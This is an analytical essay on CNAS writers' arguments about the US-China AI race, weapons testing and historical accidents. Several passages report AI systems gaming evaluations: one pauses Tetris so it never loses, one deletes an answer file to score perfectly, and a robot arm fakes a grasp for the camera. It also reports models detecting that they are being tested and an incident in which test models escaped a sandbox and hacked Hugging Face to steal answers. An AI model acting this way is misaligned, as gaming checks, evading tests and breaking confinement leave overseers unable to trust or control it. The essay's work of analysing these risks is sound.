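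Scharre now sees the military contest as one of adoption, and he has come to doubt that officials are right about the advantage of going first. He says a lead of six to 12 months for American AI companies "means nothing" to a military that is five years behind them. If so, rushing is a mistake, and better information might persuade officials to stop. But if going first does decide the contest, as it might with the cyber tool, they are not making a mistake, and asking them to calm down won't help much. Game-theoretic models of such races also depend heavily on how much a small lead is worth.

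The two governments' private assessments of each other would help test the premise that each side thinks the other is rushing, but few are public. If they showed that each military considered the other slow and careful, the premise would be false. Scharre can offer only impressions. People in Washington tell him that China will automate more readily because an authoritarian government doesn't trust its own people, but he doesn't hear this from Chinese officers.

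The weakest step in the argument is from these beliefs to less testing. Skipped tests are easy to find, but it is hard to show that a foreign rival caused them. The manager of the V-22 program, for instance, blamed a funding deadline. Better evidence would be a comparison of similar programs with and without a feared competitor, or a memo in which officials cut a test and gave the rival as their reason. The premise would be weaker if testing stayed the same or increased while fear of China grew. Scharre mostly writes that competition "could" or "may" have this effect, which is almost certainly true, but evidence is needed to show whether it happens often enough to matter.

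He has become more cautious on accidents and war. He told 80,000 Hours that a collision between American and Chinese drones would not by itself lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse, although they might feel they had to respond to look strong. A series of such accidents that both governments explained and did not pursue further would be evidence against the premise's claim about escalation. Its other claim, that a faulty weapon can hurt the country that fields it, is hardly in dispute.

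### From brittle weapons to loss of control

In 2019 Scharre worried that machines would fail. He wrote in Foreign Affairs that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans. By 2026 other writers at CNAS were describing AI systems that had acted against the wishes of the people running them.

A year before Scharre's article, Richard Danzig predicted in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that the American security establishment would repeatedly "lose control of what it creates". He meant accidents, sabotage and unforeseen interactions between complicated systems, none of which required a system to have aims of its own. He expected the pursuit of superiority to increase these risks, because a strong military can deter attacks but not accidents. He thought haste was only part of the cause, since new and opaque technologies would lead to accidents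 anyway.

Scharre's 2019 article also contains examples that look more serious now. One program learned to pause a game of Tetris just before losing, to avoid ever losing. Another deleted the file of correct answers its evaluators were using and received a perfect score. Scharre presented these as surprises caused by unreliable software. Withers, Kim and Chiu, writing for CNAS, call this kind of behavior misalignment.

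They argue that misalignment is worse than ordinary unreliability because greater capability may not cure it. A system that has learned to aim at the wrong targets will get better at finding them as it improves. Such a system can also pass its tests. In one experiment, people watching through a camera rewarded a robotic arm for grasping objects, and the arm learned to make it look as if it had grasped an object by moving between the object and the camera. Some newer models can detect that they may be in a test. In certain evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed signs of detecting a possible test over 80 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor.

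The remedy for a brittle drone is to finish testing it. But if a model behaves well because it detects signs that it is being tested, six more months of the same tests will make its developers more confident without making it safer. They need better methods, which come from research that a company rushing to compete may not fund. Withers and his coauthors acknowledge that companies have a commercial reason to solve the problem, because customers won't give important work to a system they can't trust. But they think it is hard for a company to justify diverting scarce staff and computing power from competing for customers now.

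The later CNAS writers also discuss a different kind of competition. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) include "potential loss of control" among the dangers of advanced AI. They expect competition between AI companies and competition with China to push companies toward less transparency and weaker safeguards. Their example is Google's delay in publishing safety information about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which competition between companies explains at least as well as competition with China does. They also warn, as Scharre did not, that a serious accident could turn the public against AI and cause the United States to lose its lead, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

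By the 2025 interview, Scharre's own worries had also grown to include AI agents that deceive people or copy themselves out of their developers' control. Not everyone who writes for CNAS has moved as far. A commentary in The Dispatch (2025) urged humility, since nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes no position on whether AGI will arrive, but assumes for the sake of analysis that it is imminent or already exists. It lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control as one of five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China.

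In CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan warn that "racing dynamics" could discourage companies from investing in alignment. The race they describe is between American companies trying to justify more than $700 billion of infrastructure spending in a single year. They treat an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 as the point at which misalignment moved from theory into the real world. Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to steal the answers to the test.

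Like Scharre's 2019 example, this case involved an AI system built to hack, but in his example the harm comes from ending the tests too soon. OpenAI's models did their damage during a test, and the company had not yet released one of them. A later release date would not have prevented the break-in, though a more secure test environment might have. Scanlon and Egan do not show that competition, with China or anyone else, was why the environment was insecure.

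## How CNAS authors defend competing with China while warning of a race

The main CNAS authors, Scharre, Drexel, Stokes and Remler, all want the United States to compete with China in AI, and all accept that AI could do great harm. None of them recommends competing less to keep fear of a rival from making a country careless. They disagree about where the danger comes from, so they also disagree about what kind of competition is safe.

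### Competing carefully

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre compares AI with space, cyberspace and nuclear weapons. American officials can admit that competition in those fields is risky without giving up their own satellites or missiles, and he thinks they should treat AI the same way. He wants the United States to "shape the character of the competition" so that other countries at least keep the risks in mind.

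Scharre's advice starts with what a country can do alone, which is to improve its testing and the training, doctrine and controls that keep commanders in charge of their machines. He calls better testing the most important step the Pentagon could take in the near term, and he notes that several studies had already explained how to do it. Michèle Flournoy, the CNAS co-founder, led one of them in 2020 with Avril Haines. The National Security Commission on AI concluded that AI needs "an entirely new type of TEVV" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), so more money for the old methods would not be enough. Scharre welcomed a May 2021 memo in which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, called for a testing framework with real-time monitoring and user feedback.

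Next, a government should give its rivals reasons to test carefully too. It could describe its testing in public while keeping the technical details secret. Scharre expects more from "costly signals", actions a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. For example, paying for safety research and test facilities year after year is harder to fake than a speech about responsible AI. He also wants governments to stop claiming they are in an arms race.

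Finally, rivals could try joint declarations, codes of conduct and other measures that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. Scharre warns that Russia or China might not take part in good faith.

The advice on testing is the soundest part of this plan because it is useful whatever China does. The costly signals are more doubtful. Satellite photographs of a test range don't show how good the tests are. Good testing also makes weapons work better, which is one of Scharre's reasons for wanting it. A Chinese planner who learns that the Pentagon has doubled its testing staff might therefore conclude that the Americans are being careful, or that they are about to field many more systems. Publishing safety research that Chinese engineers can use would be a clearer signal, since it gives the United States no military advantage.

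Reassuring signals also work only if the rival is rushing out of fear. If a Chinese program cuts its tests because a senior leader has set a deployment date and nobody wants to report a delay, American reassurance will not get it to restore them.

### Safety as an advantage

Scharre argues that systems that work as people intend are "a strength in the long run", even though careful testing takes more time at first and a general may not want to spend it. He criticizes senior defense officials who have described safety and ethics as a burden on the United States but not on its adversaries.

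This argument is convincing for equipment a military will use for years, such as software that tracks ships or plans deliveries. Soldiers will stop using equipment that they find fails, so the army that fielded it first gains little. The argument is less convincing for a cyber tool like the one in Scharre's Foreign Affairs example, which may need to work only once.

It also assumes that more testing will produce a reliable system, but Withers, Kim and Chiu stress in their CNAS report (2026) that the behavior of large neural networks is very hard to predict. A military might delay a system for a year and learn only a little more about how it behaves in battle. The careful side would then face all the disadvantages of waiting and get only part of the benefit.

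In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan and colleagues make a similar case for the country as a whole. They write that managing risk well is "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". They think companies lack both the security expertise and the commercial incentive to prevent the kind of disaster that would turn the public against AI. They recognize that the government can't base policy on speculation, but think that waiting for complete evidence would leave it too little time to prepare.

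They want the government to get better at noticing new dangers, changing its rules quickly, and responding to accidents. They would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, the lead agency for AI risks and give it enough money. They want Congress to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. They also want officials to plan for compulsory testing in case the voluntary arrangements fail, and to rehearse with the companies how they would respond to an accident. They even recommend working with adversaries on how to handle AI incidents as they happen.

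Most of these measures would not change a company's release date. Rehearsing the response to an accident limits the damage, but it does not make companies finish testing. Compulsory testing might, but the authors propose only to prepare for it. Their plan is easy to reconcile with American leadership partly because it requires so little of the companies that provide that leadership.

Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor, so their comparison with nuclear accidents has an implication they do not draw. If AI is similar, an accident in China could turn Americans against AI no matter how careful American companies had been. The United States would therefore have a selfish reason to want Chinese systems to be safe, and perhaps to help make them safe.

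Outside CNAS, RAND describes national competition in AI as a pentathlon whose five races are to develop AGI, gain military power, spread AI through the economy, dominate the global market and manage large-scale risk. RAND includes risk management because harm from accidents and misuse reduces the benefits a country gets from AI.

That makes safety an advantage for a country, but not necessarily for a company. A company that delays a product to make it safer loses customers at once, and may never know if the delay prevented a rare catastrophe. CNAS's 2026 study of the AI business identifies four markets: businesses, consumers, governments and the developers' own internal use. When developers use their own systems internally, no outside buyer can insist on safety. So the government will probably have to create some of the incentives for safety if it is to help the United States compete.

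### A decisive American lead

Drexel gives a very different answer in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry*. The title refers to technologies that, like nuclear weapons and spaceflight, change the basic conditions of human life. He discusses four areas in which AI might do this, and rates how much influence the United States and China have over each and how likely they are to cooperate on it.

| Area | Influence of the United States and China | Potential for cooperation |
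|---|---|---|
| Norms of armed conflict | Medium | Low |
| Power of the state over citizens | High | Negligible |
| Genetics and bioethics | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | Medium | Medium-low |

Drexel names three channels through which the two countries affect the risk of catastrophe: diplomatic agreements, meetings between companies, and the safety culture in each country. He thinks China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest danger of the three, despite the government's regulations. He expects little from diplomacy because he considers Beijing uncooperative. For these reasons, he argues that near-equality with China "would likely trigger a race to the bottom" in norms, and that the United States should seek "decisive technical superiority". He thinks getting other countries to adopt American AI may do more for safety than limited agreements with China.

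A 2023 CNAS article in Foreign Affairs had already argued that Beijing's haste had led to disasters before and could do so again with AI. It attributed the disasters partly to censorship. When officials hide an accident, the public can't demand the changes that would prevent another.

A big enough lead could let the United States refuse to copy China's lower standards. Suppose China fields drones that choose their own targets. If American drones are far better, the United States can keep requiring a person to approve each strike and still expect to win. If the two sides are nearly equal, American commanders may feel they have to drop the requirement.

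But this works only if the United States eventually uses its lead to be careful. Drexel urges it to extend the lead as far as possible, so an administration that followed his advice literally would always have a reason to wait for a larger lead before slowing down to do more testing.

A bigger lead over China, Drexel's remedy, might also make China more dangerous by worsening the behavior he fears most. If China's safety culture is the main problem, the behavior of Chinese developers and officers matters most, and people who are falling behind have more reason to cut corners. Scharre has said that he worries about the PLA taking greater risks because it feels behind. Formal models of AI races have also explored whether a longer lead makes competitors safer, but this objection to Drexel's argument doesn't depend on them.

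His view of where the danger lies looks weaker in 2026 than when he published it. Scanlon and Egan (2026), writing for CNAS, report that OpenAI apparently did not know its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the incident publicly. They add that no major American developer disputes that misalignment is a real and unsolved problem. If the most capable systems are also the hardest to control, the leading country will face the worst failures first. Meanwhile, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how Chinese experts created a national association for AI safety and development, though a new institution is not yet evidence of safer products.

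Drexel still supports some diplomacy. In his table, catastrophic risks have the best prospects for cooperation of the four areas, and he recommends that the United States do more to promote norms for military AI and for AI in nuclear command. He would also continue work on AI safety norms, but more quietly. He disagrees with the other authors mostly about how much of American policy should depend on such efforts.

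### Managing both rivalry and coordination

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Stokes argues that building AGI first would not automatically make a country dominant. A government or company would still have to apply it to useful tasks at a reasonable cost, and that might not always work. But he thinks the race to build it could increase the risk of war or disaster.

He therefore expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in "constant tension", and he advises officials to manage that tension instead of choosing one over the other. What this requires will change over time. He considers four periods: when both countries are pursuing AGI, when either is on the verge of it, when only one has it, and when both do. He also allows that these periods may blur together if nobody can tell exactly when AGI has arrived.

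Several of his nine recommendations are competitive. He says the United States should keep its money and technology from helping China develop AI, and should prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Other recommendations require cooperation, such as putting AGI on the agenda in diplomatic channels with both allies and China. He also wants better ways to track the resources that go into AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems.

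His most striking proposal is an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. They would study measures ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centers. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers.

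Stokes is asking only for a study of the military options, and a good one might persuade officials that those options are terrible. They would do better to learn this in an exercise than in a crisis. Still, his own analysis gives reasons to doubt that a strike could be worth the risk. He thinks AGI might not translate into power, and that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not treat it as the main goal. A president who ordered a strike would risk nuclear war to stop a project that might not exist and might not bring dominance if it succeeded.

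The proposal could also get in the way of the talks. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union managed to negotiate arms limits while aiming missiles at each other, but those missiles were mostly meant to deter an attack. A plan to stop a country from acquiring a technology has to be carried out before that country succeeds, which gives it a reason to hide its work and finish quickly. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was seriously preparing such a plan, they would have less reason to reveal their progress.

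Stokes recommends a system for tracking chips, data centers and model performance. This information would help inspectors check that both sides were keeping an agreement, and it would also help military planners choose targets.

In another piece, which CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarizes, Stokes and Remler argue that talking to Xi about military AI would let the United States signal strength while reducing the danger of accidents. The measures they have in mind would not put unrealistic limits on new military technology. Scharre took a similar position in 2021 but put more emphasis on domestic testing.

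### Measuring the risk instead of the lead

Remler objects to the usual American practice of measuring the competition by rankings. He writes that policy based on rankings "breeds complacency" when the American lead grows and leads to defeatism when it shrinks. He would instead ask what Chinese systems can do. A Chinese system that can carry out a cyber campaign on its own threatens the United States even if an American system could do it better.

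He therefore recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published only three assessments, each weeks or months late. He also wants the Energy Department to test Chinese systems in a classified program and another agency to warn American organizations about the dangers. None of these measures requires an American company to release anything sooner.

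This is a serious problem for Drexel's approach. Anyone can download many of the Chinese systems that worry Remler, and they remain available even if an American model is better. A lead can still help with some dangers, for instance if American defenders use better AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do. So officials need to know which danger they are trying to reduce before they can say whether a lead would reduce it.

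Remler applies his principle mainly to China. He complains that Western experts have exaggerated the risks of systems "built under the rule of law" while excusing Chinese developers. The rule of law makes it easier to investigate a company and hold it responsible afterward, but it doesn't make the company's model less capable of breaking into a network. The OpenAI incident was also a danger in absolute terms, and the same reasoning would support prompt independent assessments of American models.

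### Where the advice conflicts

Scharre and Drexel give opposite advice about what American officials should say. Scharre wants them to openly acknowledge the risks of military AI and avoid talk of an arms race. Drexel wants them to offer the world an ambitious vision of American AI, "focusing less on risks". He believes American warnings about existential danger have alienated developing countries, some of which fear that rich countries will use safety rules to hold them back. China has encouraged that fear.

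The two address different audiences, so some compromise is possible. American officers could talk frankly with Chinese officers about accidents while diplomats offered useful and affordable AI to poorer countries. Compromise is harder on the goal of decisive superiority. The United States can't announce that goal to Congress and its allies without Beijing hearing it, and according to Scharre, such an announcement encourages a rival to hurry.

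Scharre has not always followed his own advice. He, Egan and Vivek Chilukuri wrote CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), which urges the Trump administration to cut red tape and "enable continued AI dominance". It also says the administration should keep China from fully closing the gap in capability. This can be reconciled with his 2021 article, because that article was about armed forces fielding systems too early and the 2025 paper is mainly about where companies develop new ones. The 2025 paper also asks for stronger security at data centers and for high-risk models. But Chinese officials reading a call for American dominance might not notice the distinction.

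The authors also disagree about how much a lead matters. Drexel thinks a decisive lead could prevent a race to the bottom and help steer AI in a humane direction. Stokes doubts that even reaching AGI first would bring dominance by itself, and Remler thinks that watching the size of the lead distracts officials from immediate dangers. If Stokes and Remler are right, the United States should sacrifice less for each extra month of lead than Drexel suggests, and should be more willing to give up a month for testing.

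### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticize racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by those who want the United States to win such a race. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman still find three dangers in racing.

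One risk is war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this risk if China did not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then China would not be racing. Secrecy might also work, but the data centers and their electricity use would be very hard to hide. Otherwise, China would hold back only if it thought it could win, in which case the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

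Katzke and Futerman's argument contradicts Drexel's view that near-equality is more dangerous. Under their assumptions, a large American lead is more likely than near-equality to provoke an attack.

Another danger is loss of control. A system would probably have to improve extremely quickly to overpower every other military and every rival AI. Its developers would have little time to find new methods of control, and competition would tempt them to move people and money away from that work. The system would also be powerful enough to destroy the country that built it.

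The last danger is domestic. If superintelligence can defeat any foreign army, the few people who control it can also overpower everyone else in their own country. Winning a race in the name of democracy might therefore end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a rational government might still race. In one of their examples, American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system if they race, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if they hold back. The officials consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they race. They would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 percent.

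For this reason the authors describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country most prefers that both hold back but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In their illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other country holds back. A country can then expect 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. An agreement could therefore survive even if inspections were far from perfect.

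That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff a country gets from racing alone. If the payoff is 9 instead of 2, each country must be more than 50 percent confident that the other will hold back for holding back to be the better choice. If it is more than 10, racing is better whatever the other country does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries choose sensibly but end up worse off than if both had held back. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to think the payoff is low. Someone who expects the United States to keep control of superintelligence and use it well will choose a high one.

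The authors think inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which satellites can see, and would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

CNAS authors can answer much of this criticism. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and they doubt that arms control could work for AI as a whole. Their argument therefore does not cover Scharre's advice about drones and other military systems. Stokes rejects the assumption that the winner would automatically dominate. The criticism applies to Drexel only if the superiority he wants is great enough to threaten China's survival.

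Even so, Stokes's exercise provides some support for their fear of war. They predicted that a country falling behind in such a race would consider attacking the leader's project, and Stokes now wants Washington to study how it might stop Beijing's project.

### Whether weaker rules buy a lasting lead

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticizes what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country should postpone safety rules until it has won the race. It argues that this belief makes sense only if the lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first improves security more than poorly supervised systems damage it.

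Abiri notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year, even though the United States had around ten times as much computing power for AI. Abiri explains that methods spread through published research, open models and people changing jobs, and that developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of performance.

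The test scores exaggerate how far China caught up. When the leading models get nearly every answer right, a weaker model can close the gap on the test while remaining well behind on harder work. American companies were still some months ahead in 2026. But even a steady lead of a few months is far from the lasting superiority that Drexel wants, and he himself points out that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union did not last long.

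On the second point, Abiri argues that good rules can speed up innovation. The British financial regulator created a "sandbox" where companies could test new products under supervision, which cut authorization time by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

These examples show that a well-organized regulator is faster than a badly organized one, but not that rules have no drawbacks. The drug reforms, which included company fees that helped pay for reviews, are a good argument for funding a testing body such as CAISI properly, as Egan, Michaels and Withers recommend.

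One of Abiri's examples supports the other side. To show that China also regulates AI, Abiri reports that a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot for about six months. When a lead is only months long, a six-month delay can use up most of it. Later Chinese models got through the assessment within weeks once the paperwork was standardized, so the delay depended on how well officials had organized the review.

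Abiri thinks weaker rules would make countries less secure, leaving them more exposed first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AGI that nobody controls. A country would take on these risks permanently for an advantage that would end soon, when rivals gained the same capabilities.

Abiri cites CNAS publications, including the piece Scharre wrote with Egan and Chilukuri, as examples of the belief in early leadership. The criticism fits that piece's call to cut red tape, but it better fits politicians who oppose nearly all AI regulation. CNAS authors can also reply that a country can lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. For example, Egan and Michelle Nie want tighter controls on the machines that make advanced chips, and such controls would not require any American developer to skip a test.

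Abiri doubts that such controls work for long. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched an earlier OpenAI model using chips that American export rules had restricted. Training reportedly cost about $6 million, though the full cost of development was probably much higher. Export controls may still give the United States some time, but that time would make the country safer only if developers used part of it for testing, which the controls don't require.

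### Whether there is a better alternative

Drexel anticipates the objection that a race for supremacy could make AI less safe. He replies that the competition is "unavoidably already underway, with no better feasible alternatives". It is hard to dispute that the competition is unavoidable and already underway, but that doesn't settle whether an official should spend the next billion dollars on more computing power or on better tests, since the competition would continue either way.

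The claim about alternatives is weaker. Drexel treats an unlikely agreement as the main alternative to superiority, but there are others that don't depend on China's cooperation. One is Scharre's advice to improve testing at home. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes another, in which the United States would concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster during the race to advanced AI rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The country would make its AI systems more resilient and develop defenses against its adversaries' rapidly changing military AI, so that its leaders still had choices later.

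In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps gives another reason to move quickly. She argues that much of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close AGI is, because governments may misjudge one another. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten that period but leave less time to learn how to test and control the systems, so her argument is strongest if misjudgment between governments is more dangerous than the technology itself.

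Drexel's best reply to Katzke and Futerman can use their own numbers. Under their model, with no inspection system for superintelligence today, an official who thinks the chance of Chinese restraint is below one in nine should race. Drexel's low opinion of Beijing would put him in that position. But in May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI, which is at least a reason to check whether that opinion is still right. Such an official also has a reason to fund better inspection methods while racing, since without them there is no safe way to stop.

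## Historical accidents as evidence

Scharre argues that fear of a rival leads to less testing, and he supports this mainly with past accidents and rushed programs. Nearly all of these cases involved haste, but the reason for it matters, because a budget deadline or a competitor's product can also rush a program when no foreign government is involved. The table lists his cases, with two from the Cold War that fit his claim more closely.

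| Case | Main pressure | Check that suffered | Did investigators connect the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-22 crash, 2000 | Budget cut, late schedule | Test flights at high rates of descent | Partly: testers said the gaps weakened warnings to pilots |
| F-35 production, 2007 | Late schedule, faith in computer models | Flight tests before production | No accident to investigate |
| Challenger, 1986 | Crowded launch schedule | Launch restriction over damaged seals | Yes |
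| Uber test car, 2018 | Commercial rivals | Second safety driver | No: they blamed the driver and weak safety management |
| Boeing 737 Max, 2018–19 | Commercial rival | Safety analysis of new software | Yes, in Congress |
| Soviet R-16 missile, 1960 | Foreign rival, political deadline | Draining the fuel before repairs | Partly: they criticized hasty decisions |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Foreign rival, political deadline | Hazard review of a rehearsal | No |

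### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an airplane. It crashed four times between 1991 and 2000. Seven people died in 1992, and the two crashes in 2000 killed 23 Marines, a figure given at a U.S. House hearing. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes all 30 as service members, but the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, an independent group appointed by the defense secretary, reported that those killed in 1992 included contractor staff.

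Three of the crashes have no clear connection to skipped tests. In the 1991 crash, two of the three sensors that measure the aircraft's rotation were miswired. In 1992, leaking oil caught fire in an engine. In December 2000, a hydraulic line failed and exposed a software flaw that laboratory tests and four years of flying had not revealed.

The other crash killed 19 Marines near Marana, Arizona, on April 8, 2000, during a rehearsal for evacuating an embassy. Two Ospreys were approaching an airfield at night, and the second was descending very fast. A rotor that sinks into the air it has just pushed down loses lift, a condition called vortex ring state, and adding power makes the loss worse. A helicopter in this state near the ground will usually land hard but upright. The Osprey has a rotor at each wingtip, and when only one lost lift, the aircraft rolled over.

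Scharre's figures for tests of this hazard, 33 flown out of 103 planned, match those in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter to the defense secretary, but GAO's 103 were test conditions for the aircraft's flying qualities in general, including vortex ring state. Managers cut the list to 49 to save money and time, and pilots flew 33. The 16 they didn't fly were for a heavily loaded aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 knots. The Marana Osprey was carrying 15 infantrymen at about 40 knots when it went out of control, though nobody can say whether any of the 16 tests would have revealed the danger.

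The pressure came from Washington. Nolan Schmidt, the program manager at the time, later said the Navy Department was about to take $100 million out of the next year's budget. Rotor and Wing's *The Dream Machine* (2010), an excerpt from a history of the aircraft, reports that managers expected to save $50 million and a lot of time by dropping some descent tests. They also had a technical reason, since the few tests already flown had gone well and helicopter pilots already knew not to descend faster than 800 feet per minute at low speed. None of these accounts mentions a foreign rival.

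The military's legal investigation named the fast descent at low forward speed as the primary cause, and poor crew coordination in the lead aircraft as a contributing factor. It did not blame the missing tests, but the Navy's testers, whom GAO quotes, said that "incomplete developmental testing" had left the pilots' manual without a strong enough warning. The flight simulator did not reproduce the loss of control either. The Pentagon's testing director said that nobody had expected the aircraft to roll as it did.

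Later tests showed what the program had missed. Between November 2002 and July 2003, pilots flew 62 descent tests from 10,000 feet, according to Rotor and Wing. A rotor went into vortex ring state 11 times, and each time the aircraft rolled on its own. The pilot recovered by tilting the rotors forward, usually within two seconds. Engineers also added a warning light and a recorded voice to the cockpit.

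The later tests, however, left the descent limit at 800 feet per minute, FlightGlobal reported, and the Marana aircraft was descending at more than 2,000. Full testing would have taught the pilots why the limit mattered and how to recover, which might have saved them. But they were already exceeding the limit, and at 300 feet they had very little room to recover.

GAO thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft. A weapon that failed a test looked less attractive and might lose funding, so managers had a reason to delay the hardest tests. The V-22 panel likewise described Pentagon testing as a report card for possible cutbacks. Managers can also make a test easier to pass. Before the V-22's final trials, they cut the number of critical questions about its effectiveness from seven to four and raised the allowed takeoff distance from 500 feet to 3,000 feet.

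This is also competition, but between American programs for the same money. Fear of China could make it worse by adding another deadline. It could also ease it, because Congress is less likely to cut a program it thinks the country urgently needs, and a manager with secure funding can accept a failed test.

### The F-35

Scharre's statement that the F-35 went into production before its first test flight comes from Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of purchasing. Breaking Defense (2012) quoted Kendall as calling the decision "acquisition malpractice". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, however, the first F-35 flew late in 2006, a few months before the Pentagon approved the first stage of production in April 2007.

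The correction hardly helps the Pentagon. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2007) calculated that at the time of the decision one aircraft would have flown and less than 1 percent of the testing would be complete. The full test program was to last seven years and take more than 11,000 flight hours. It had started late but its end date had not moved, so there was less time for tests. GAO wanted the Pentagon to buy no more than 24 aircraft a year until tests had shown that each of the three versions flew properly. The Pentagon reduced its planned purchases but rejected the recommendation, saying its plan balanced technical risk, money and the services' needs.

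Kendall said officials had trusted computer models too much. Simulation was supposed to make it safe to build and test at the same time, but it wasn't precise enough. His explanation is a useful warning for anyone who hopes to save time on AI in the same way, but it doesn't involve a foreign rival.

The harm GAO warned of was also of a different kind, namely higher costs, delays and missing capabilities. The estimated cost had already risen by $31.6 billion since fiscal 2004. The F-35 supports Scharre's point that a slow bureaucracy can still skip a step, but it has almost no value as evidence about accidents.

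### Challenger, driverless cars and the 737 Max

Scharre cites the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a case of an organization distorting its own view of a risk. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. NASA had restricted launches after earlier shuttles came back with damaged seals, but then waived the restriction for one flight after another. The presidential commission that investigated found that the agency was under relentless pressure to fly more often.

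Diane Vaughan, a sociologist Scharre cites, argued that each safe return made the damage seem more normal to NASA's managers, so they did not knowingly gamble. If she is right, a military in a hurry could lower its standards without anyone deciding to, and officials who sincerely denied cutting corners could be wrong. But NASA's schedule came mostly from its promises to Congress and its customers and had little to do with competition with the Soviet Union.

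Scharre says only that competition "may have played a role" in driverless car accidents, citing a magazine article about Google and Uber. In the crash that investigators studied most closely, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber was trying to catch up with Waymo, Google's sister company, and had recently gone from two safety drivers in each car to one. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the remaining driver had been looking at a phone. It also criticized Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers but did not name competition as a cause.

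Boeing's 737 Max is a much stronger case. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The fault was in software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. This software was separate from the autopilot, which Scharre's wording suggests was at fault. Boeing was rushing to respond to a new Airbus model. It made the software more powerful during development without properly redoing the safety analysis, and it wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. In 2020, investigators for the House transportation committee tied such decisions to the pressure to compete with Airbus.

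So pressure from a rival can lead an organization to weaken its checks, with fatal results. The 737 Max also supports Scharre's view that safety is worthwhile in the long run, because American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing lost far more than it had saved. But Boeing could lose orders to a rival selling to the same airlines, whereas a military that delays a drone doesn't risk losing customers to the Chinese army.

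### Two accidents in the Cold War

The American and Soviet missile and space programs are a better test, because each government was trying to beat the other. On October 24, 1960, an R-16, a new Soviet intercontinental missile, exploded on its launch pad in Kazakhstan, killing at least 74 people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a practical answer to American missiles, and Nedelin wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution in November. When the fueled missile developed faults, engineers repaired it on the pad without draining it, which would have taken weeks. An electrical error then started the second-stage engine.

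A government commission blamed the control system and criticized the test's managers for overconfidence and hasty decisions. This is the closest of these cases to Scharre's argument, since it has a foreign rival, a skipped precaution and a disaster. But the holiday deadline makes it hard to say how much of the hurry was due to competition with the Americans, because the Soviet Union might have rushed a project with no foreign rival for the same anniversary.

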